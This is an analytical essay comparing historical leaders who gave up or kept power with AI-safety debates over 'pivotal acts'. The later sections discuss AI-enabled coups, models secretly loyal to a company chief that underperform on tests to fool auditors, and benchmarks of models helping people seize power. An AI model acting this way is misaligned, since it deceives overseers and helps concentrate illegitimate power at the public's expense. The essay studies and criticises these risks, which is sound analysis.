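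San Martín broke his promise by leaving while Spanish armies still held the centre and south of Peru. *San Martin protector del Peru su obra gubernativa*, a history of his government, gives three reasons for his departure: he disliked political office, he was losing support in Peru, and in July he had failed to get the help he wanted from Bolívar, who had liberated much of northern South America. His opponents called him "King José", though he wanted a European prince, not himself, to be king of Peru. He told his friend Tomás Guido that he would have to shoot some of his own officers to restore discipline, and that he could not bring himself to do it. He also said that Peru had no room for both him and Bolívar.

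San Martín wrote in his farewell, *Proclama del General José de San Martín despidiéndose del Perú*, that a successful soldier, however selfless, is a danger to new states. The deputies seem to have agreed, because although they voted him a pension, following the example of Washington, they met in secret the next night to discuss the risk that he might attack them. A week later they worried that he would seize the southern provinces.

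San Martín had given power to a weak congress. The Spanish occupied so much of the country that residents of Lima represented many of the provinces. In February 1823 army officers forced the congress to accept a president of their choice, and in February 1824 the congress made Bolívar dictator. Bolívar's army secured Peru's independence by winning the decisive battle that December, but San Martín's departure did not give the country a stable elected government.

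### De Gaulle resigns and waits

De Gaulle led the Free French from London during the German occupation and headed the provisional government from 1944. In October 1945 voters elected a Constituent Assembly and approved his plan to limit it to seven months and let it dismiss the government. In November, as Archontology records, the assembly elected him head of government by 555 votes to none.

De Gaulle resigned on 20 January 1946. According to TIME's *France: Au Revoir?* (1946), the Communists and Socialists were planning a constitution with an all-powerful legislature and wanted to cut military spending by a fifth. He opposed both. He told his ministers that he would not lead a government that the parties kept attacking. Three days later the assembly elected a Socialist, Félix Gouin, in his place.

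Le Monde's *France at the crossroads* (1946) observed that the greater a leader is, the more he endangers the normal working of institutions, and suggested that democracies may be ungrateful to great men out of an instinct for self-preservation. De Gaulle did not resort to unlawful means when he found that he could not govern as he wished within the law.

De Gaulle had not given up on power, though. His secretary had said he was retiring from politics for good, but in June he gave a speech at Bayeux setting out the constitution he wanted. *France and de Gaulle* (1946), an editorial in New Zealand's *The Press*, concluded that nobody should have taken the secretary literally. In 1947 he founded a party, but it failed to return him to power and he dissolved it six years later.

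Charles de Gaulle returned to power in May and June 1958, when soldiers and settlers had rebelled in French Algeria and the army was threatening to land paratroops near Paris. Parliament voted him in and gave him six months of rule by decree. He used that time to draft a constitution with a strong president, which voters approved. In April 1961 generals in Algiers rebelled against him, and he took emergency powers under that constitution. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. He resigned for the last time in 1969, after losing a referendum.

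### Portugal's officers and their veto

Portugal's Armed Forces Movement was a group of mostly middle-ranking officers who were tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa. On 25 April 1974 it overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years and promised an elected constituent assembly within a year. Voters chose the assembly exactly one year after the coup. The Socialists won 38 percent of the vote, and the Communists, whom many radical officers favoured, won about 12 percent.

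The officers had protected their position beforehand. *Revolutionary Council (Portugal)* dates the Council of the Revolution, a body led by the president and the heads of the armed forces, to 14 March 1975, just after a failed right-wing coup. In April the Movement got the main parties to sign a pact that guaranteed the officers a role for several years, whoever won the election. Some radicals thought the revolution had given them a better mandate than any election could. In July the Movement's assembly backed a plan for a network of popular assemblies that would have bypassed the parties, much as Lenin had set the soviets against Russia's Constituent Assembly.

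Portugal's radicals failed because the army was divided. Socialists filled the streets, while moderate officers organised against the radicals and forced out the prime minister who supported them. On 25 November 1975, troops directed by António Ramalho Eanes put down a revolt by left-wing paratroopers. Western European governments also helped by offering Portugal aid only if it became a multi-party democracy. Like Portugal's Socialists, Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries had won an election, but few soldiers in Petrograd were willing to fight for them.

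A second pact in February 1976 reduced the officers' role without ending it. Under the constitution that took effect in April, the Council could block laws it judged unconstitutional and made all laws on the armed forces. Voters elected Eanes president that summer. *A Pacted Transition* (2024) counts three more pacts after these two, on Eanes's election, his re-election and the revision of the constitution, and treats them as decisive to the transition's success.

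The veto ended because the constitution let parliament remove it. The parliament elected in 1980 could amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority, and in 1982 it abolished the Council and transferred its power to review laws to a constitutional court. Cromwell's Instrument of Government had given Parliament no such power of amendment.

Myanmar's generals also handed over part of their power, in 2011, but they could still block any constitutional amendment. The constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army and required more than three-quarters of the votes to change its main provisions. A party the generals opposed won landslides in 2015 and 2020, and in February 2021 the army took back full control. The amendment rule can't fully explain why Myanmar's generals kept power and Portugal's officers gave it up, since the Portuguese officers could also have used force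 in 1982. But by then most of them accepted civilian rule, and six years of elections had given them time to see that they could tolerate it.

### Touré's date

In March 1991, protests against Mali's military dictator, Moussa Traoré, turned into riots. More than 160 people died in clashes with security forces before the army refused to continue the repression, according to Freedom House's *Enabling Environments for Civic Movements and the Dynamics of Democratic Transition*. Touré, a lieutenant-colonel, arrested Traoré and took power.

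Touré's first promise was vague. The Los Angeles Times' *Leader of Mali Coup Promises Democracy* quotes him as saying that the army would return to barracks after establishing "social justice and total democracy", a goal he could have pursued for decades and would have judged for himself. But within days the officers had joined civic groups in a transitional committee. According to UNHCR's chronology, the committee promised elections before the new year and set 20 January 1992 for the army's return to barracks. Sharing power with civilians had given the promise a deadline that everyone could check.

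The committee missed the date by less than five months. A national conference drafted a constitution, voters approved it in January, and local, parliamentary and presidential elections followed. The government was negotiating with Tuareg rebels in the north during this time and signed a peace agreement in April. Malians could see each step, so the delay did not look like an excuse to keep power. Touré did not stand for president, and he left office on 8 June.

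Touré returned as an elected president in 2002. Soldiers overthrew him in March 2012, a few weeks before an election in which he was not running. He died in 2020, and The Conversation's *Remembering Amadou Touré, Mali's soldier of democracy who left a problematic legacy* describes Malians mourning him as one of their greatest leaders.

### Rawlings leaves twice

On 4 June 1979, junior soldiers put Flight Lieutenant Rawlings of Ghana's air force in power. Elections were due two weeks later. People had been demanding a return to constitutional rule since 1975, according to *Review of Petitions*, part of the report of Ghana's later reconciliation commission. The previous junta had already set up an assembly to work on a constitution. Rawlings let the elections go ahead, and on 24 September he handed power to the winner, Hilla Limann.

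Rawlings's rule was short but violent. The junta executed eight senior officers, including three former heads of state. Rawlings later said he had tried to stop some of the executions. In an interview quoted in *1979*, on the history blog Executed Today, he called himself "a partial hostage" to the soldiers' anger and said "I had no force". He had an obvious reason to say so, but a junta put in power by a mutiny probably had limited control over its own troops.

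When he handed over power, he also warned the new government that it was on probation, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Chapter 4. Government and Politics*. He overthrew it on 31 December 1981, citing its failures. In effect, he had kept the power to remove the elected government, though no law gave him that power.

Rawlings then ruled for nineteen years, first as a dictator and from January 1993 as an elected president. The 1992 constitution limited presidents to two terms. At the end of his second, he supported his vice-president, John Atta Mills, who lost the election to the opposition's John Kufuor. Rawlings left office in January 2001.

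By then he had good legal protection. Ghana's constitution bars courts from holding members of his military government liable for anything they did in office, and Parliament may not amend that clause. MyJoyOnline reports that Obed Asamoah, a former member of the government, defended the clause as a contract between the coup makers and Ghanaians. The jurist A. K. P. Kludze replied that offering people freedom only if they agreed to protect their oppressors would be blackmail. The reconciliation commission recommended a new referendum on the clause, according to CDD-Ghana's *Never Again* (2024), but in 2012 the government accepted advice to keep it.

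### What the departures have in common

The next table compares these leaders with three governments that stayed in power. Each row describes their position when they decided whether to leave, and the last two columns are rough judgements.

| Case | Time in power | Public date? | Elected body ready? | Safe exit likely? | Could others withhold money or troops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1783 | 8½ years | No, the end of the war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
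| San Martín, 1822 | 13 months | Yes, after two delays | Yes, but weak | Yes | Yes |
| De Gaulle, 1946 | 19 months | Yes, for the assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Portugal, 1976 | 2 years | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Touré, 1992 | 14 months | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rawlings, 1979 | Under 4 months | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Rawlings, 2001 | 19 years | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law | Partly |
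| *Stayed:* Cromwell, December 1653 | 8 months | Yes | No | Doubtful | Hardly |
| *Stayed:* French Convention, October 1793 | 13 months | No, "until the peace" | No | Doubtful | Hardly |
| *Stayed:* Bolsheviks, January 1918 | 10 weeks | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Hardly |

Short tenure does not separate the leaders who gave up power from those who kept it, because the Bolsheviks had ruled for only ten weeks when they dissolved the Constituent Assembly. A public date doesn't separate them either. When a ruler breaks a promise tied to a public date, everyone learns of it at the same moment, but this matters only if some of them can act, and in Russia the people who objected most had no troops.

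Every leader who gave up power had an elected body to hand it to, while two of the three governments that kept power had none. The Bolsheviks had one, so an elected successor may be necessary but is not enough. Whether one exists also depends partly on leaders' willingness to leave, since San Martín, Touré and the Portuguese officers had to arrange the elections themselves.

The idea that leaders give up power when they can leave safely fits these cases fairly well. Most of these leaders had few victims who might seek revenge, and Rawlings had an indemnity by 2001. But in 1979 he handed over power even though he had reason to worry about the families and friends of the officers his junta had shot. Limann's government retired him from the armed forces but did not put him on trial.

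The clearest difference between the leaders who gave up power and those who kept it is how much they depended on others. Washington relied on Congress and the states for pay and supplies, San Martín needed Bolívar's soldiers, and de Gaulle needed the assembly's votes and American aid. The governments that kept power had armed supporters nearby, and their opponents could not have cut off their funds quickly. But leaders who depend on others don't always step down. Nigeria's Yakubu Gowon needed his fellow officers' support, but he cancelled his handover anyway and lost power to them the next year.

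Character alone can't explain why Rawlings handed over power in 1979 and seized it again in 1981, but it did matter in some cases. San Martín chose to leave rather than shoot his officers, a choice many other rulers in this history would not have made.

The leaders also differed in what they expected to happen if they gave up power. Washington had no reason to think Congress would invite the British back, nor did Touré have reason to think voters would restore Traoré. Cromwell expected a free Parliament to persecute the godly, and Lenin expected the Constituent Assembly to undo his revolution. De Gaulle thought the parties' constitution would be bad for France, but he seems to have thought the country could survive it and would need him later.

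The cases are few, and dependence and these expectations predict the same outcome in almost all of them, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Most of the famous resignations also reveal little about vanguards, whose members believe that their successors would bring disaster. The radical officers in Portugal came closest to that belief, and other officers had to defeat them by force.

### Could Washington have stayed?

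Thomas Jefferson thought that George Washington's moderation had probably saved the American revolution from ending, as most others had, in the loss of the liberty it was fought for. He may have been right, but that depends on whether Washington could have kept power if he had tried. This is hard to judge, because a leader who could not have kept power leaves much the same record as one who chose to give it up.

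There is some evidence that Washington could have kept his power. He was the most admired man in the country, and his officers were angry enough to consider mutiny. In June 1783 a few hundred soldiers demanding their pay surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting, and its members fled to New Jersey.

Washington's army would have found it much harder to rule the country than to chase out Congress. The thirteen states had their own governments, militias and taxes, and most of the soldiers were farmers who wanted to go home. Cromwell's army had taken over a single national government with a working tax system, but Washington's would have had to collect money from thirteen state governments. Washington was trying to calm the officers at Newburgh when he told them their plans were impossible, but he was probably also correct.

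A resignation is stronger evidence of a leader's character when the leader was more likely to have been able to keep power. Suppose half of all victorious generals would keep power if they could. If only 20 percent are able to, there is a 56 percent chance that a general who resigns would have done so even if he could have stayed, which is only slightly above the initial 50 percent. If 90 percent are able to, the chance is 91 percent. San Martín, who had disloyal officers and a stronger rival nearby, is closer to the first case, while Washington is harder to place.

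But leaders also help determine how easily they could stay in power, often long before they leave. Washington sent most of his army home six months before he resigned. A general who meant to keep power would have looked for reasons to keep the army together. De Gaulle asked voters to approve an assembly that could dismiss him, but Cromwell had the drafters of his constitution remove the principle that his powers were on loan from Parliament. People at the time could see these choices while they could still respond, but they could not know whether a leader would leave until the day came.

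## The argument for decisive action by a safety-minded AI group

Some people who work on AI safety think that the first careful group to build a sufficiently powerful AI would have good reason to expect a catastrophe if it held back, whereas George Washington had none when he returned his command to Congress. They argue that somebody less careful would soon build a similar system and lose control of it, so the group may have to use its own AI to stop everyone else from building one. Critics in the same field reply that even planning to do this makes a catastrophe more likely.

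Both sides usually speak of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Much of the debate took place in 2022 on the web forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most participants agreed that AGI could kill everyone but disagreed about who should prevent it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned about AI for more than two decades. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that dangerous AI becomes easier to build over time because the necessary chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He wrote that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that an agreement among all the large developers to hold back would only delay the danger unless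 hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

He also thought a careful group couldn't solve the problem by building something weak and harmless. A sponge is harmless, he remarked, but building one doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. So while only a few groups have AGI, one of them must carry out a pivotal act large enough to stop the rest. That would take an AI powerful enough to be dangerous itself, since if people could do the job alone or with a weak AI, they could do it now.

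Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and offered it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He chose it because he thought people would not accept any known pivotal act in public debate. He may have been right, but this leaves outsiders with no real plan to judge.

He has since put his hopes in governments. In 2023 he called for an international halt to the largest AI projects, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that violated it. *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (Religion News Service, 2026) reports that he condemned an alleged attack on OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, by a man who had cited his influence, and insisted that "only law can prevent extinction".

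In *The Problem*, MIRI expects human extinction if anyone, however well-intentioned, builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. This is a reason for even a careful group not to act alone. The case for a pivotal act therefore applies only to a group that can control its AI, and a group could easily be wrong about whether it can.

### Acts that stop short of ruling the world

Defenders complain that critics take "pivotal act" to mean a dictatorship. Mayer (2023) argues in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* that many people confuse the idea with using AGI to take over the world, and describes a pivotal act that needs no single controlling body.

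Arbital lists other possibilities. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are far smarter than anyone alive today. Another is to have a limited AI copy fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which would give them about 27 years in a single day to work out how to make AI safe. Arbital treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technology as only a borderline case.

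None of the fifty researchers would have to govern anyone. But a group that could do decades of research overnight might soon have decisive AI, meaning AI that would let it overrule every other power. Whether it held back would then be up to the group itself.

Some defenders of decisive action accept that no small group should decide humanity's future. They would use AI only to end the immediate danger, then leave the larger questions to a healthier and wider process without locking in their own values. They expect any group skilled enough to control AGI to be unusually sane, and say the serious researchers they know already want to hand the decision about humanity's future to others.

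This promise is more thoughtful than Lenin's, since it was made with the temptation in mind. However, the group itself would decide when the danger had ended and which process was healthy enough to take over. The same defenders doubt that committees could manage the crisis, so they might also find fault with any committee that asked for the power back.

### Critch's case against planning it

Andrew Critch answered the argument in two posts. In the first, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought an AGI developer should forcibly shut down all the others. The methods he had in mind included hacking rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, flooding the public with propaganda and making threats.

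Critch first considered how such a plan would affect the group itself. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and they would struggle to cooperate honestly with outsiders. As the group grew, its members would know one another less well, and a newcomer who questioned the plan might look like a possible traitor. If the group then gained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves, which would make rash decisions hard to stop.

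The plan would also affect rivals long before anyone carried it out. Employees change jobs, so other companies would learn of it and might fear for their property and physical safety. Each would have more reason to rush to build powerful AI first, which would leave less time for caution. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that the plan also endangers the group's own chief executive, because staff willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might one day leave with a stolen copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

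Critch accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one of them probably would. But he denied that the first group to build AGI must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He argued that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to neutral, influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in rules.

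He thought humanity should have some means of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objected to AI developers preparing to do it themselves. Rome similarly separated the people who declared an emergency from the dictator who took command.

Critch's alternative, the pivotal process, would divide the work among organisations. Some might design the pulse devices, others install them in different countries, and others make the internet more secure. Although he didn't predict that this would succeed, Critch argued that it would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would fear that a single laboratory was about to impose its will.

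These are predictions about how people would behave, and Critch had no example of a group that had planned a pivotal act and then acquired the means to carry it out. His account of suspicion inside a group is still plausible, and the Jacobins' treatment of moderates fits it well.

### Replies to Critch

Several readers said Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. Advocates of pivotal acts know that a worldwide effort would be better, but they don't expect one. One reader wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another challenged Critch to start with something much easier, such as a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. (In 2025 the US government paused funding for some of that research, which is a good deal less than a worldwide ban.)

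Yudkowsky replied that the pivotal process sounded gentler only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. A treaty enforced by many states would also need coercion, as Yudkowsky's own proposal for airstrikes shows. But states that share control can restrain one another, which employees of a single company can't easily do to their management.

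A commenter called Rob B argued that a project can cause less harm itself while leaving the world in more danger. His example was the American regulator that held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but let the virus spread. He expected careful AGI projects to be slower than careless ones even without extra partners and procedures, which might add a fatal delay. He also thought that anyone who saw even a 10 percent chance of the world needing a pivotal act should want people to discuss it openly. That seems right, and it would let critics find the flaws in a plan before anyone could act on it.

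Another reader thought the group's intentions hardly mattered, because a well-designed AGI would tell its owners whether to act alone. This argument works only if the AGI is trustworthy and its owners accept advice they dislike. Rivals also couldn't check what the AGI had said.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely ordinary politics is to succeed. Suppose regulation has a chance g of preventing a catastrophe. If it fails, a group that has prepared a pivotal act has a chance s of preventing one instead. But preparing frightens other people and lowers g by an amount d. Preparation improves the overall odds only if

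d < s × (1 − g) / (1 − s)

Suppose s is 10 percent. Someone who gives regulation a 10 percent chance would accept losing all 10 percentage points, while someone who gives it a 60 percent chance would accept losing only about 4. The two can agree on how much fear the plan would cause and still disagree about whether to make it.

The calculation counts only survival and leaves out what a successful group would do with its power afterwards. It also assumes that only one group prepares. If several did, each would lower the chance that regulation works.

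One reader questioned the premise, accepted by both Critch and Yudkowsky, that other projects must stop. A careful group with a lead might instead use its AI to develop vaccines, deter attackers and help countries reach agreements. Its success would depend on whether defence can keep up with attack. If one careless project can kill everyone before anybody responds, deterrence won't help much.

### Ngo on resistance to power-seeking

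In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) extended the criticism from pivotal acts to the AI safety movement as a whole. He called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people worried about AI for jobs and grants, and keeping research secret. Ngo, who was then working at OpenAI, stressed that he wasn't accusing anyone of selfishness.

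All advocacy groups do some of this. Ngo thought the AI safety movement did more of it because its members felt unusually strong urgency and responsibility, judged actions mainly by their results and focused on elites. Many also believed the rest of the world wouldn't act until it was too late.

Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere group from a selfish one when both are gathering power, so they judge by the effect on the balance of power. Ngo considered this sensible because people often seek power first and invent good reasons for it later. As examples of the backlash, he cited criticism of companies that withheld their models, hostility to billionaire donors and a movement to speed up AI and make it open to everyone.

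Ngo's most important point is that people who think it is their job to *ensure* that things go well try to control others, because anyone else's bad decision could ruin their plan. When others resist, the planners become more worried and seek still more control. Cromwell got into a similar spiral with his parliaments. Ngo recommended contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates, including informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power.

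He also warned that as people realise how valuable control of AI is, those who are extremely good at power struggles will join in. Careful groups that rely on gaining power would then find it harder to win.

A later reviewer on the forum accepted most of Ngo's facts but saw no value in the post as strategy. The reviewer thinks American politics will polarise over AI safety as the issue becomes prominent, however modestly its advocates behave. Even if that is true, seeking more control could still do further damage.

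### What developers feared about one another

OpenAI's founders discussed a similar argument in private years earlier. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If AI was coming anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

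Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*).

The next year Musk's own colleagues had the same fear about him. OpenAI needed billions of dollars, and the founders were negotiating over a new company in which Musk wanted to be chief executive and a major shareholder. On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They warned that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Musk had said he didn't want such control,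 but they wrote that the negotiation had shown otherwise.

Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk in an email that he feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a structure that let Musk do the same. They also questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive. Musk called the email the final straw and told them to either start something on their own or keep OpenAI as a nonprofit.

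The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Everyone involved was bargaining for position, so they had a motive to accuse one another. The emails still show that people who knew one another well, and who all said they wanted to protect humanity, wouldn't rely on each other's promises about AGI.

Mistrust also led to more competitors. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. This fits Critch's prediction that fear drives racing, although the hope of making a fortune must also have played a part.

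### What companies say about their own power

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its AI, Claude, to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It also tells Claude to suspect manipulation if it becomes persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good.

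That last instruction goes against a secret pivotal act by a company, however good the company's reasons. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so it could change both. The rule would be a much firmer limit if outsiders could check the training and prevent such a change.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, Amodei discusses the danger that AI companies might seize power. He admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. The companies control the data centres and the best models and know the most about using them, and some reach an enormous public every day. He argues that their governance deserves close scrutiny.

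OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. Few companies have made such an offer, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. The October 2026 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, asks them to be faithful to human intent and protect human agency, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

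### Comparisons with the Bolsheviks

Some people who follow AI have compared its researchers with Lenin's party. One online critic said that the researchers, like the party, see themselves as a vanguard, have a utopian vision, and dismiss criticism because they think history is going their way regardless. Someone replied that likening a group to a notorious one adds nothing. They argued that charities, governments, engineers and parents also override people's wishes for their own good, so anyone who objects to that should object to it directly. The critic answered that society accepts the authority of parents and governments but has given AI researchers no such authority.

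Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who shares some of Yudkowsky's outlook, traces Yudkowsky's worry about AI to a deep mistrust of nature and of "bare intelligence". Lenin similarly mistrusted what workers would come to believe on their own. Yudkowsky may well be right to mistrust an AI that nobody can control, but a plan to act without the public's consent also requires mistrusting the public's judgement.

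The comparison fits some people in AI safety much better than others. Critch and Ngo want to involve more institutions, and Yudkowsky now asks for laws. The comparison fits best when a company building AGI thinks nobody else can be trusted to build it.

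## Which causes of entrenchment carry over to decisive AI

A company that used decisive AI to stop its rivals would fit the definition of a vanguard, but unlike earlier vanguards it would draw its power from AI. Earlier vanguards often stayed in office because of civil wars, party struggles and enemies who wanted revenge, and the company might face none of these. But rulers who were forced out mostly left because soldiers, officials and colleagues stopped obeying them, and the company might not need such people.

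### People who can refuse

This loss of dependence is central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the Oxford research group Forethought. The report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and similar work. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and their reluctance to follow illegal or cruel orders limits what he can do. AI workers, and robots that could fully replace soldiers, would remove that limit.

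Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea, where various commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. Mali's army also refused to continue the repression in 1991. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a junta in Ghana that gave up power because discontent was so widespread that society stopped cooperating. He says that with powerful enough AI, the junta might have replaced the people it needed.

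Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier. A head of state or the head of a company might get an institution to adopt AI that openly obeys him alone. The head of an AI developer might build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to him, and these could pass that loyalty on when they design their successors. Or a few people might have sole access to the best AI for weapons, hacking and strategy. Each makes the others easier. For example, openly loyal AI inside a company could build in the secret loyalties with no employee there to report it. A company that had stopped all its rivals would have sole access from the start.

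Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI system could greatly change the chance that an illegal order is carried out. Suppose the order needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12 percent of the time. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all decide the same way, so the chance that they all obey is close to 90 percent. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch one another, and some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions because everyone else stayed out. But if the AI would reliably refuse, all the copies would refuse, which would make them more dependable than any human army has been.

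### Whether AI would refuse

In Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they want Claude to be dependable in this way. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes their comparison of Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", and observes that people usually attribute this kind of conscientious refusal only to soldiers, doctors and others with real moral commitments.

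*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 23.6 percent of requests to take power from someone else, and 41.3 percent when a whole society would lose it. These rates don't show how the models would respond to an order to stage a coup, because the requests named no means, legal or illegal, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning. The differences between models are more worrying, because average refusal rates across all the power-related requests ranged from 1 to 35 percent. A user who wants help can therefore look for a compliant model, and a company can train one.

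AI that always follows rules has a different weakness. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting round rules that were absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after engaging with the reasons the rule did not deserve obedience. AI with this habit might hinder a coup and then protect the new regime once the regime had rewritten the law, as Sulla did when he had the Roman assembly pass a law making him dictator.

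Somebody also has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which two authorities each claim to be lawful. Davidson and colleagues see a problem with each option. If AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole. They recommend a huge effort to test unusual cases in advance.

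Even clear rules protect the public only while they stay in force. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the document has no rule about who must approve changes to it. He thinks it is too early to make changes difficult, which is reasonable for an early draft on such hard questions. But without an approval rule, the refusals the document requires restrain Anthropic's customers much more than its leaders.

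### A majority that nobody needs

Cromwell and the Bolsheviks lacked majority support but still needed the majority's money and labour. The cost of war with Spain forced Cromwell to call the Parliament of 1656, and angry peasants made the Bolsheviks ease their economic policy in 1921. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argues that AI could end this dependence, because a country would no longer need healthy, empowered citizens to compete with others. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the situation in countries that depend on income from oil and other natural resources, whose governments tend to be less accountable because they don't rely on taxpayers.

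A group that needs nothing from the majority also has less reason to oppress them. It would not have to seize grain or conscript peasants, and people might be grateful to it for preventing a catastrophe, so it might win the kind of free election that Cromwell and Lenin would have lost. But its popularity could fade, and the public could not then put pressure on it by withholding taxes or labour.

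The group would also have less need to justify itself. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who want more power today have to offer supporters an ideology to rally behind. The Bolsheviks had to defend their press closures before a committee where 24 members voted against them. A leader whose staff were all AI might never have to win such a vote.

### Deciding when the task is finished

Stopping a few rival AI projects is a much narrower task than building socialism or a godly nation. Outsiders might also be able to confirm that the projects had stopped, because large data centres are hard to hide. Rome's dictators usually gave up power on time, partly because everyone could see when their tasks were finished.

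But the danger would not end when the rival projects stopped. If Yudkowsky is right that dangerous AI becomes easier to build over time, somebody would have to keep watching for new projects until nobody could build it. That point is at least as hard to recognise as the calm Robespierre was waiting for. In the rule for ending an emergency, p × L > C, the chance p that the danger returns might never fall.

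A fixed date avoids this problem, but two years could be a very long time for decisive AI. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At that rate, the systems would do about 60 to 730 years' worth of thinking in two years, enough for the company's lead to become permanent before the promise came due. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that a temporary law could instead expire after a set amount of computation.

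### Checking the company's claims

Control of secret intelligence has helped rulers exaggerate threats, and an AI company could have even more information that others lack. Its own systems might be the only ones able to judge what a rival could build. Davidson and colleagues warn that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

AI could also make some claims easier to check. *Policy ideas* argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they think out loud and leave records that other AI can search. An inspecting AI might examine secret evidence and tell the public only whether the danger was real. The French public had no such way to check Robespierre's claims about hidden conspirators.

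How much such an audit reassures anyone depends on the quality of the auditor's tools. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system is secretly loyal to the company's chief. If an audit catches 80 percent of such systems and raises no false alarms, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the company is so far ahead that the audit catches only 20 percent, a pass lowers it only to about 8 percent. Stopping all the rivals would make audits weaker still, because rivals are among those best able to audit the company.

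### Leaving without fear

A company that took control by computer might kill nobody. It would not have to win a civil war or fill prisons, so it should have less to fear from its successors than the Bolsheviks did. Other countries might still want to punish it for wrecking their AI projects, but an amnesty for damaging computers would be easier to accept than one for murder.

In the earlier model, a ruler leaves only if staying is more dangerous than leaving, by enough to outweigh the benefits of office. He can leave more safely if he has ruled mildly, but decisive AI also makes it safer to stay, because nobody can overthrow its owner. If his risk of punishment in office is only 1 percent, he will probably stay even when his successors are certain to forgive him. He would leave only if he gained almost nothing from office or disliked it, as San Martín did.

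Officers who give up power and return to barracks keep their weapons, which helps protect them. A company that hands over its only decisive AI has no such protection from whoever receives it, but if it secretly keeps a working copy, it has not really given up power.

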